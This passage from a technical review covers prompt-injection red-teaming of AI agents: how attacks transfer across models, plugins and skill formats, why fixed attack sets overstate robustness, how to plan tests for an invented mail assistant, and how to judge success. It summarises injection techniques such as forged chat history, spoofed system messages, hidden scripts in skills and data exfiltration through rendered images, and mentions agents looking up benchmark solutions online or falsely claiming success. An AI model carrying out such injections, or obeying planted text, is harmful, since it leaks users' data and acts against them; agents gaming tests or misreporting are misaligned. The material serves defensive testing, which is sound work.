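The simulated agents also leave out many of the differences between real products. *Learning to Inject* notes that AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 disrupted this by asking for clarification first. Real products may also require approval, which the previous experiments on harnesses show can make a large difference.

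The distinction offers little reassurance to a company defending a product, because a trained attacker can write new text for each target and can improve greatly with further training. After more training against Muse-Spark-1.2, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 82.3% of cases on that model, up from 35.5%. It also succeeded in 73.9% of cases on the newer Muse-Spark-1.3, up from 22.0%, although Meta had reported that the new version was better at resisting injections.

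### Flaws in shared components

When two products use the same faulty component, an attacker may be able to use the same technique on both without relying on the model. The LangChain flaw was an example, but its public record doesn't give the number of affected products. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without building one. More than 10,000 public websites used these plugins.

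With some plugins, the visitor's browser sends the conversation history to the chatbot with each request. Eight of the 17, used by about 8,000 websites, didn't ensure that this history was genuine. A visitor could therefore change it, for example by adding a fake reply in which the chatbot agreed to break its rules. The visitor wouldn't need to find a new flaw for each website.

The visitor's potential gain would still depend on the website. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours has little to steal, while one that can look up other customers' orders would be a serious target. The count measures how many websites share the weakness, and an attacker could probably do real harm on fewer of them.

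The same plugins share a second weakness, but whether an outsider can exploit it depends on the website. Fifteen plugins had tools that added the website's content to the chatbot's prompt without separating the owner's text from text by others, such as customer reviews. An attack works only if strangers can write something on the website that the plugin will read. About 13% of the e-commerce websites had already exposed their chatbots to such content.

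Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports a larger but less certain figure for the Model Context Protocol. In one of the protocol's modes, an application starts a tool server by running a command on its own machine. The security company OX Security found that attackers could inject their own commands this way. It linked the problem to ten entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

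Anthropic, which created the protocol, says the behaviour is expected. Unless the protocol changes, each product's developers have to control who can influence the command, and some will do this better than others. The estimate of 200,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many installations an outsider could attack.

The IDEsaster flaws also came from features that many products shared. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* names ten affected products. The Hacker News reports that 24 of the flaws have their own CVE identifiers, which suggests vendors had to fix many of them separately.

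A shared format can spread an attack even if the format has no bug. Anthropic published a standard format for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) hid a harmful script in each of 100 real skills and had a model rewrite the instructions until the agent ran the script or the attempts ran out. Across the same four models, the agent ran the script in an average of 80.7% of tasks in Claude Code and 80.5% in OpenClaw.

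The similar rates suggest that the method depends little on which of the two harnesses loads the skill. They don't show that a finished skill would work unchanged in both, because the method revises a skill when it fails. Jia and colleagues did test finished skills on new models. Skills made for GLM-4.7 succeeded 49.8% of the time on GPT-5-mini and 35.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the attacker could revise the skills for those models, the rates rose to 83.8% and 47.0%.

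The last column of the table below rates the evidence only for the change named in that row. For example, strong evidence that an attack transfers across models gives little reason to expect that it transfers across applications.

| What the attacker reuses | What changes | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The model | Attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time elsewhere; attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones | Strong, from thousands of replays in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
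| Exact wording | A button becomes a link | Success fell from 46–66% to 6–9% | Moderate; TRAP used 35 pairs on one site |
| Template with a new goal | The simulated scenario | One template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios | Weak, because the number of failures is unknown |
| Tuned gibberish | The model family | Below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Moderate; Hofer and colleagues used one source model |
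| Universal wrapper | The task area | Little loss on Qwen3-4B, no success on GPT-5 | Weak to moderate, with only one area left out of practice |
| Trained string | The goal and task area | 10.0% on the source model | Weak; *Learning to Inject* used eight cases |
| Trained attacker that writes new text | The task area, benchmark or model | Some success in every area and on every model | Strong for simulated agents in Yin and colleagues' tests, untested on real products |
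| Knowledge of a flaw in a chatbot plugin | The website | Eight plugins exposed about 8,000 websites | Strong for exposure in *When AI Meets the Web*, weaker for actual harm |

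## What can generic red-teaming show, and what does it miss?

Generic red-teaming means attacking an application, or just its model, with material not designed for that application. The simplest version replays a fixed set of attack texts. A public benchmark such as AgentDojo adds simulated tools, user tasks and a program that checks whether the attack worked. An off-the-shelf scanner, such as the open-source garak, sends a library of known attack prompts to a model or chatbot and grades the replies. A company that buys access to a model can also read test results in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model.

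### What fixed attacks are good for

Fixed attacks require few runs of the agent. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares several automated attackers on AgentDojo. Replaying the benchmark's own attack text takes one run for each of its 949 scenarios. The paper's most thorough method, which writes new attacks for every scenario, took about 305,000 runs.

Because the text stays the same, it can also be used to compare models roughly. It succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and in 4.1% of a sample of 97 scenarios with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

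Fixed attacks also help catch regressions. If a team replays the same attacks before every release, any large change in the results must come from the product. For example, the web agent Skyvern became much easier to hijack between versions 1.0 and 2.0, and replaying the attacks before the 2.0 release would have revealed this.

When an application fails a generic red-teaming test, the result is informative because anyone can copy a published attack text that works. A pass is much harder to interpret, because an attacker whose first text fails can write another.

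### Fixed injections and adapted ones

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much difference rewriting makes. Their benchmark contains 38,675 web pages with planted instructions. In 32,187 of them, the instructions come from real websites that a working browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept those instructions word for word and rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy.

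For the attack experiment, the researchers sampled 1,024 tasks and ran seven models on each, in a sandbox with files, messages and invented private data. The first attempt used the original text. If it failed, language models diagnosed the failure and rewrote the text. They could change its wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The search ended at the first success or after 64 attempts, and the researchers set the success conditions in advance.

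| Model | Original text, one attempt | Ceiling for 64 repeats of the original | Adapted text, up to 64 attempts | Adapted text, goals that change files, messages or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
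| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. But this compares one attempt with as many as 64, so some of the increase could come from repetition alone. The ceiling in the table is a calculation of how much repetition could explain. If task $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of falling to the original text on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, then 64 repeats would break at most this share of the $N$ tasks:

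$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{64}\right] \le 1-(1-\bar p)^{64}.$$

The two sides are equal only if every task is equally easy to attack. In practice, the original text probably works fairly often on a few tasks and never on most, so the true effect of repetition would be much smaller than the ceiling. Even the ceiling is far below the measured result for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, so rewriting must account for much of the increase on those models. For Flash-Lite, the ceiling at 64 attempts is too high to be useful, but after eight attempts the adapted texts had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks, compared with a ceiling of 28%.

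The results from the fixed texts were also a poor guide to which models were safer. On the first attempt, 6 attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 and 21 against Sonnet 5, but Kimi K2 was the easiest of the seven models to attack once the text could change.

Attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 tasks (27.73%). The attacker searched separately against each model, so the same text did not necessarily work on all of them. If the models' failures were unrelated, attacks would have succeeded against all seven on only about 12% of tasks. Some tasks therefore seem easy to attack whatever the model, and switching to another of the seven would not help on those tasks.

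In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported a similar gap in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing attack on AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an attack that a red team developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In a separate test, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

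Fixed attacks can make a defence, as well as a model, look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on their pages and placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections and cut the attacks' success rate from 4.00% to 1.37%, a reduction of about two-thirds. Against adapted attacks, it cut the success rate from 93.55% to 84.18%, a reduction of about a tenth. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%. Successful attacks did take more attempts on average with the detector in place, which could matter if somebody is watching for repeated failures.

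### Which techniques a test includes

Even a tester who adapts every attack may keep returning to the same few tricks. Damianakis and Psounis therefore want testers to report coverage alongside the attack success rate. They explain the reason with an inequality. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be all the classes of attack technique, and let $R_c(f)$ be the share of scenarios in which a target $f$ survives the best attacker who uses only class $c$. A test that includes only some of the classes, $S$, measures

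$$\min_{c \in S} R_c(f) \ge \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c(f).$$

The left side is the target's apparent robustness, and the right side is its true robustness. Omitting classes can make the target look safer than it is, but never less safe. It looks safer when the omitted classes include the one it resists least, while omitting only classes it resists well changes nothing.

This holds for the worst case and when a scenario counts as broken if any attack works. It doesn't hold for an average over attacks, which many benchmarks report, because removing a class of attacks that the target resists well would make the target look worse.

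Generic red-teaming can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google safety report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker used only one technique, forging extra turns of the conversation, the model held out in 36%. The general attacker could also use this technique, so it evidently missed many attacks that would have worked.

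To measure coverage, testers need an agreed list of techniques. The same researchers had published one, PIAtlas, a month earlier in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). It sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, ignoring what the attacker requests and how the text reaches the model. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques and more than 130 sub-techniques. The researchers used it to label 4,663 attack templates from public datasets and 4,000 entries from LLMail-Inject, the contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The table shows the share of templates that use each class, and most templates use several.

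| Class | What the text does | Public datasets | AgentDojo | LLMail-Inject contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Cancels earlier instructions or adds a step to the task | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Imitates a trusted source, such as a system message or a finished answer | 35% | 94% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Disguises the instruction, for example in code or another language | 5% | 8% | 69% |
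| Social engineering | Gives a reason to comply, such as authority or urgency | 29% | 89% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | Invents a persona, game or fictional world | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the reply or forbids a refusal | 8% | 0% | 12% |

The contestants attacked an assistant with working defences, and their attacks used disguised text far more often than those in public datasets. A defence that does well on AgentDojo has faced few disguised instructions and no templates that rely on scenario framing or output coercion. But the contest involved only one application, so attackers elsewhere might favour other techniques.

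AutoPI is an attacker built on this list. For each scenario, a model writes one injection for every sub-technique, then diagnoses and revises the ones that fail. The model is given the attacker's goal and the user's request, which a stranger usually wouldn't have. Damianakis and Psounis ran two versions of it on AgentDojo, one that goes through the whole list and one that only rewrites the benchmark's own text. They compared both with other attackers, including PIMiner, which collects successful strategies in advance, and the trained attacker from Yin and colleagues. The table's success rates on Qwen3.6-35B come from runs that gave each adaptive attacker the same computing budget, but the coverage figures and the Haiku results come from runs with different budgets.

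| Attacker | Scenarios broken, Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios broken, Haiku 5.5, of 97 | Classes that worked on Haiku 5.5, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed text | 10.4% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| AutoPI, whole list | 42.9% | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed text | 68.2% | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | 84.1% | 21 | 5 | 4 |

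On Qwen, Yin and colleagues' attacker broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full search, but its coverage was narrow, with over 99% of its successful texts claiming some kind of authority. A developer who fixed that weakness might stop most of those attacks but learn little about any others.

AutoPI's lead in coverage is less impressive than it looks. AutoPI wrote its attacks using the same list of techniques that the researchers used to score them, although the models that labelled the texts didn't know which attacker had written them. Coverage also depends on the number of successes. When both had 98 successes, AutoPI's full search covered 22.9 techniques on average, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner.

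The differences on Haiku 5.5 are too small to rank the attackers. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but AutoPI broke six scenarios and the rivals each broke four or five.

The Haiku results show that a fixed text isn't always far off. It broke four scenarios, and no adaptive attacker broke more than six, even with hundreds of attempts. The BrowseSafe++ results were very different, for several possible reasons. Haiku 5.5 is newer than any Anthropic model in that study. The model that wrote AutoPI's injections was also weaker than some of those that Chen and colleagues used, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. And most of the goals in BrowseSafe++ required only a changed answer, which was easier to achieve than a changed file or setting. The two studies can't separate these explanations. A tester who had run only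 the fixed text on Haiku 5.5 could not have known that the result was close to what stronger attackers would find.

Any fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues collected real injections and counted the different combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Part of this growth would happen even if attacks didn't change, because rare combinations turn up as a collection gets larger, but a benchmark fixed at the end of 2025 would lack all 133 later combinations.

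### Training on too few kinds of attack

Developers often use successful attacks as training data, so a model can remain vulnerable to attacks that red-teaming missed. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case in which adding many similar attacks to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The original experiment gives weaker support for this than the citation suggests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on ordinary fixed attacks and on attacks generated by the automated attacker RL-Hammer, which mostly followed two templates. The 25.7% and 30.7% are success rates for a single family of attacks, apparently before and after the whole training, so they don't isolate the effect of the generated attacks. Although the model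 got worse against that family, the average success rate across the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 61.9% to 49.5%.

In a later, more direct test, several of the same researchers ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on one set of 560 training tasks and collected the successful attacks (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PIPETTE*). Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unseen attack methods. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

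The researchers repeated the comparison with another model and another training method, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four settings. But each test used only 40 tasks, and the biggest difference was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three settings differed by only one or two. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also notes that the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken, which makes the hijacking rates unusually high.

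He and colleagues think both attackers kept rewording a few successful strategies. To check, they had a model describe the strategies in each attacker's collection of attacks, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those descriptions explained unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off near 0.20 even as the collection grew. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early rounds. Their own attacker, which is rewarded for strategies it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60.

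This supports their explanation, although a language model did the scoring. Comparing the two collections doesn't prove that additional attacks of the same kind do harm, because RL-Hammer and PISmith differ in more than the number of attacks they find. But it is a good reason to ask a vendor how many different techniques its tests included, since several thousand successful attacks may be mostly rewordings.

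### When a test gives the wrong answer about an application

Even if a test included every class in PIAtlas and rewrote each attack until it worked or the budget ran out, it could still miss a product's most serious flaw. By design, PIAtlas leaves out how the attack text reaches the model and how the interface displays the answer. When Damianakis and Psounis applied it to 13 real incidents, none needed more than three of the six classes, and in many of them the decisive trick was in the delivery or display.

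EchoLeak, for example, used only instruction manipulation and social engineering. Its more unusual steps exploited Copilot's image display and a Teams service, which a benchmark with its own simulated mailbox doesn't include. Copilot's model could pass every scenario in such a benchmark and still leak data through Teams.

Microsoft's red team concluded in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testers should start from what a system can do and where people use it, and that red-teaming is different from safety benchmarking. In one of its cases, a video-processing application contained an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media program, which let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf. A library of attack prompts would be very unlikely to find this flaw.

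Capitella and Cross (2026), security consultants who test LLM applications, likewise argued in a conference talk that probing a model in isolation is not enough. They recommend tracing inputs and outputs through the application's logic to see whether they can cause a concrete harm, such as data theft or cross-site scripting. For example, Quarkslab took over an administrator's account in an attack that began with a chatbot repeating some HTML, which most prompt scanners would probably not count as a failure.

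Generic red-teaming can also report a danger where there is none. A generic test records a success whenever the model obeys the planted text, even if the product has no tool that could carry out the request. Harm might still be possible by other routes, such as an image in the answer, so the tester has to check each one before dismissing the result.

Damianakis and Psounis show how often controls outside the model can stop an attack that the model would follow. They replayed successful AutoPI injections for 351 scenarios, unchanged, against three system-level defences. The injections succeeded again in 7.7%, 2.6% and 8.3% of scenarios. An attacker who adapted to the defences would probably do better, and the defences reduced ordinary task completion by 18 to 32 percentage points. Still, anyone who judged these systems by the model's results alone would have greatly overestimated the risk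 from those particular injections.

Whether a successful injection is harmful also depends on its goal. In BrowseSafe++, adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker only wanted to change the answer, but on 7.90% of those that required a change to files, messages or settings. A wrong answer from a holiday-planning assistant might waste a little of the user's time. But if another program acts on the answer without checking it, as in automated screening of job applications, the 40.57% figure is the relevant one.

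Some generic tests only show the model a page and ask whether it contains an attack, without giving the model a task. The answer is a poor guide to how the model behaves when it does have a task. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both ways. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked to classify it.

The results of such tests also depend on how the application presents the page. When models received pages as Markdown instead of HTML, their detection rate fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for some kinds of attack, such as those that tell the agent to adopt a new role, but by only about four points for obvious commands to ignore previous instructions. Both formats contained the full text of the injection. A detection rate measured on HTML is therefore not a reliable guide for a harness that converts pages to Markdown.

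### What a system card tells a deployer

System cards have become more useful as developers have moved beyond fixed attacks. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic warns in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed datasets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Anthropic also runs adaptive tests for coding and computer use, in which the attacker gets a lot of information and repeated tries. Both Anthropic and Google still replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 models, which makes their models easier to compare.

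Separate results for each surface, meaning each place where a model reads untrusted text or acts on it, are more helpful than one overall rate. The Opus 5.5 card reports that training the model to recognise injections in tool results had made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pasted into the chat. An average over both surfaces could have hidden this problem. A company whose users paste in CVs or emails from suppliers needs the result for pasted text, even if the rate for tool results is low.

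Even a result for the right surface was measured in the developer's own test harness. Zhu and colleagues' tests of one model in six coding agents suggest that a system card's coding figure could be far too high or too low for a particular product. The number of attempts also matters, because a 1% attack success rate on a single attempt is a much greater risk than 1% after 100 attempts.

A system card mostly helps estimate one link in the exploit chain, the chance that the model follows planted instructions once they are in its context. A deployer can reasonably use the card to rule out a weak model or choose which techniques to try first, but has to measure the other links on the finished application.

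## How is one application tested?

To test one application, a team works out where a stranger's text can enter it and which harmful operations that text could trigger. The team then tries to trigger those operations by entering text at those points in a copy of the application.

The example here is an invented assistant that a company's employees use for mail and calendars. In chat, it can search mail, read attachments, open web pages, send mail, create forwarding rules and add events to the user's own calendar. It also writes a briefing each morning on the day's meetings. The interface renders its answers as Markdown, including images from any web address.

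### Assets, attackers and paths

The team first lists what an attacker would want, which here is mainly the contents of the mailbox and the ability to send mail in the user's name. An attacker who can read the mailbox may also get into the user's other accounts, because websites send password-reset links by email.

The team then lists possible attackers. Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they require, from typing into the application to tampering with the training data. The example covers only outsiders who email an employee, send a meeting invitation or publish a web page, because anyone on the internet can do these things.

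A standard checklist can reveal gaps in both lists. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to LLM-based systems, uses STRIDE, which names six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Repudiation is easy to forget, and for this assistant it means asking whether an investigator could use the logs to tell an email the user requested from one triggered by planted text.

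The tester next lists the application's sources, tools, permissions and rendering paths (the places where text from a conversation later appears on a screen). The security company Trail of Bits did something similar when Perplexity hired it to test Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the auditors divided the product into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and then looked for tools that moved data between them, such as the one that fetches web pages. Those tools were the likely ways to get private data out.

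Rendering paths are easy to miss because the dangerous text may never pass through the model. *From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) describes a chatbot that listed its web sources under each answer. The page displayed the sources' titles and descriptions without encoding them, so a script in the description of a public profile ran in the user's browser. In a customer-support chatbot, a script that Nastaj typed ran in Nastaj's own browser, which is nearly harmless. But it also ran when an administrator opened the conversation in a separate admin application, which a test of the chat window alone would have missed. An anonymous visitor could use this flaw to steal the administrator's session.

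*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) divides an application into an outer shell of ordinary software, a layer that assembles prompts, and the model. Traditional testing mostly covers the shell, while AI security analysis concentrates on the model, so a team that uses only one kind of specialist is likely to leave part of the application untested. The team can check its coverage against the *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit known for its web security guidance. The guide has separate tests for indirect injection, unsafe outputs, the limits on an agent's behaviour and plugin boundaries.

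### From 20 pairs to a test plan

The assistant's inventory contains four sources: email bodies, attachments, web pages and meeting invitations. It also contains five sinks: sending mail, creating a forwarding rule, opening a web address, displaying an image or link, and adding an event. Opening a web address is a sink because the address can carry stolen text. The four sources and five sinks make 20 pairs.

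To test a pair, the tester writes it as a hypothesis with a technique and a condition for success. One hypothesis might be that an attachment imitating a system message can make the assistant forward all new mail to an outside address, because the harness creates rules without asking the user. The attack succeeds if the forwarding rule exists afterwards. PIAtlas has six classes of technique, so one hypothesis per class for each of the 20 pairs makes 120 hypotheses, or 1,200 runs at ten runs each.

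Many of these runs would be wasted. Suppose the harness loads invitations only for the morning briefing, when the model has no tools. An invitation can reach only the display, which removes four pairs. Suppose the harness also refuses to send mail or create rules for the rest of a conversation once the assistant has opened a web page. That removes two more. The team should confirm these six blocks by sending each forbidden request straight to the harness, without the model. Ordinary code enforces the blocks, so a few direct checks are more informative than hundreds of attempts to persuade the model.

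The team then ranks the sinks by severity. A forwarding rule is the worst, because it keeps leaking mail after the conversation ends. An event on the user's own calendar, with no outside guests, is mostly a nuisance.

| Source | Send mail | Create forwarding rule | Open web address | Display image or link | Add event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | 10 runs | 50 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs | 1 run |
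| Attachment | 10 runs | 50 runs | 10 runs | 10 runs | 1 run |
| Web page | No path | No path | 10 runs | 10 runs | 1 run |
| Invitation | No path | No path | No path | 10 runs | No path |

Each number is a count of runs per hypothesis, and every open pair has six hypotheses. The plan needs $6 \times (9 \times 10 + 2 \times 50 + 3 \times 1) = 1{,}158$ runs. This is slightly fewer than before, but the most dangerous operation gets five times as many runs per hypothesis.

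The team should also consider severity when reading the results. The 57% success rate in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), is an average over five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and the rates for individual goals differed widely. Stealing a large amount of data rarely worked, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because the damage would be great.

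### Building the test copy

The test copy should use the real product's code, prompts, model version, permissions and display code, because a reconstruction can be much easier to attack than the original. This was true of the coding products that Xie and colleagues rebuilt. The team invents the accounts and their contents, and directs every outside address to a server it controls.

The team puts a different random string in each private document. If one of these strings reaches the team's server, the team knows which document leaked. Searching for the strings can miss a leak, because an attack can encode the data or, as CamoLeak did, send it one character at a time. The team should therefore investigate every unexpected request to the server.

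Cutting the copy off from the real internet protects other people and the accuracy of the results. CAISI found that agents had solved some tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, by finding the solutions online. GPT-5 did this three times and o3 once. These tasks were scored as solved, and the use of online solutions was visible only in the transcripts.

Each attack needs a benign control, which is the same request with the same document but without the planted instruction. If the assistant fails the control, its failure to carry out the attack may only mean that it is broken. The tester should also add the planted text without removing anything the user needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the planted text has replaced the bill. The agent can't complete the task even if it resists the attack, so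 the benchmark understates the agent's usefulness.

An attack can also fail because the assistant stops to ask a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 often did this in *Render Before Reading* (2026), as it had in *Learning to Inject*, and no attack on it succeeded with its default prompt. The researchers therefore added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. A team testing a product should keep the product's own prompt, because customers will use it. The team can add a simulated user to answer the assistant's questions, since a real user might well reply "yes, go ahead".

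### How many runs are enough?

An attack that fails ten times in a row may still work fairly often. If its true success rate is 5%, it has a $0.95^{10} = 60\%$ chance of failing in all ten runs. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with the results. For $x$ successes in $n$ independent runs, with $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

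When there are no successes, the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$.

| Runs without a success | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.3% |

For counts of zero, *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents connected to business software, uses a quicker approximation called the rule of three. It divides three by the number of runs, so a count of zero in 100 runs gives an upper bound of 3%. This is slightly lower than Wilson's figure because the bound is one-sided.

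Pooling all 1,158 planned runs would estimate only the average success rate across the hypotheses. If every run failed, the upper end of the interval for that average would be 0.3%, but any hypothesis with ten failed runs could still have a true rate of 28%. Pooling can also hide a serious flaw. If one attack worked in all ten of its runs and every other run failed, the overall success rate would be less than 1%.

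The formula assumes independent runs, but attacks that share a task often succeed or fail together. *PACE* (2026), which evaluates a defence for agents with tools, therefore resamples whole tasks when it estimates uncertainty. Because a crash could be mistaken for a successful defence, the paper also reports timeouts and crashes as a separate rate, and removes a result from its main table if more than 5% of the runs failed for technical reasons.

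Repeating a test any number of times doesn't put a bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate. The interval applies only to the attack that the team ran, on the same model and with the same settings. An attacker who sees it fail will write a different text, and the earlier failures don't limit that text's success rate. Even a tiny change can affect the result. One of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet used a fake system warning that happened to contain three spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it, so a tester who had started with the correct spelling might have recorded a pass.

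The team should therefore set aside some of its budget for people or programs that revise failed attacks, and report how many attempts they had. *AgentRedBench* compares one attempt, three attempts with the same text, and three attempts with revisions. The difference between the last two measures how much revising helps beyond simply trying again. Revising added only about four percentage points when the scenarios contained an explicit instruction that already helped the fixed text.

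### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The check that decides whether an attack succeeded is called an oracle. The most direct kind inspects the system afterwards, for example by looking for a new forwarding rule or a request that reached the testing team's server. A second kind checks the tool-call trace, which lists the calls the model issued and the ones the harness ran. A third uses another language model to judge the record.

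| Oracle | Can report a false success when | Can miss a real success when |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The user's own request causes the same change | The check reads the wrong data, or nobody thought to look for that effect |
| Tool-call trace | The model requested a call that the harness blocked | The harm needed no tool call, as when the browser loads an image |
| Model as judge | The assistant claims to have done something it didn't do | The assistant hides what it did, or the judge believes a harmless explanation |

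State checks are usually the best choice, but they are software and can contain bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a bug involving τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The benchmark's scoring function resets the database and replays a reference solution to compute the expected result, but never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is safe because it records the agent's result first. Chen's harness scored the runs afterwards, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Over 4,320 runs, it reported a success rate of 94.3% when the correct figure was 65.5%. In a security test, a similar reset could erase the evidence of every successful attack.

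Chen recommends testing the oracle as well, partly with cases where the answer is known. For the mail assistant, a tester could create a forwarding rule by hand and confirm that the check reports it, then run an ordinary request and confirm that it reports nothing. Chen also put seven kinds of defect into scoring code for three targets. The full set of tests caught 54 of the 57 cases where a defect could be distinguished from correct behaviour, but none of the tests detected a check that was too lenient about numbers.

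Traces are most useful for finding the step where an attack failed. When using them, the team also has to decide what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* reports strict success, where the attacker's goal is completed correctly in every detail, and relaxed success, which also includes harmful calls with wrong or missing arguments. An email sent to a misspelt address does no harm this time, but the model has still obeyed the attacker. The strict figure is better for estimating present harm, and the relaxed one for deciding which hypotheses need more runs.

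Model judges are the least reliable of the three. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested how well five judge models could tell real successes from false ones, in which a customer-service agent reported finishing a task but the database showed it hadn't. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because the judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

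Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but that result is weaker evidence. The test compared agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure. Neither group had completed its task, so even a perfect judge of completion would have scored about 0.5.

A judge with better evidence can be accurate. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, the judge had access to the execution log and the files the agent had produced. It agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 runs, and all four errors were false alarms. The paper cites a significance test with a p-value of 0.125 as showing no evidence of systematic disagreement. That is the lowest value the test can give with only four disagreements, so the test could not have detected a bias.

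Even a fairly accurate judge can swamp a test with false alarms when real successes are rare. If $\alpha$ is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly flags and $\beta$ is the share of successful attacks that it misses, then

$$ASR_{observed} = (1-\beta)\,ASR_{true} + \alpha\,(1-ASR_{true}).$$

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of attempts to get models to break their safety rules, gives this formula and compares its judge with human reviewers on 279 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless cases and missed 18 of 122 violations, so $\alpha$ was 9.6% and $\beta$ was 14.8%. With those error rates, a judge scoring 1,200 runs with 12 real successes would find about 10 of them and count about 114 failures as successes. The reported success rate would be 10.3% instead of 1%.

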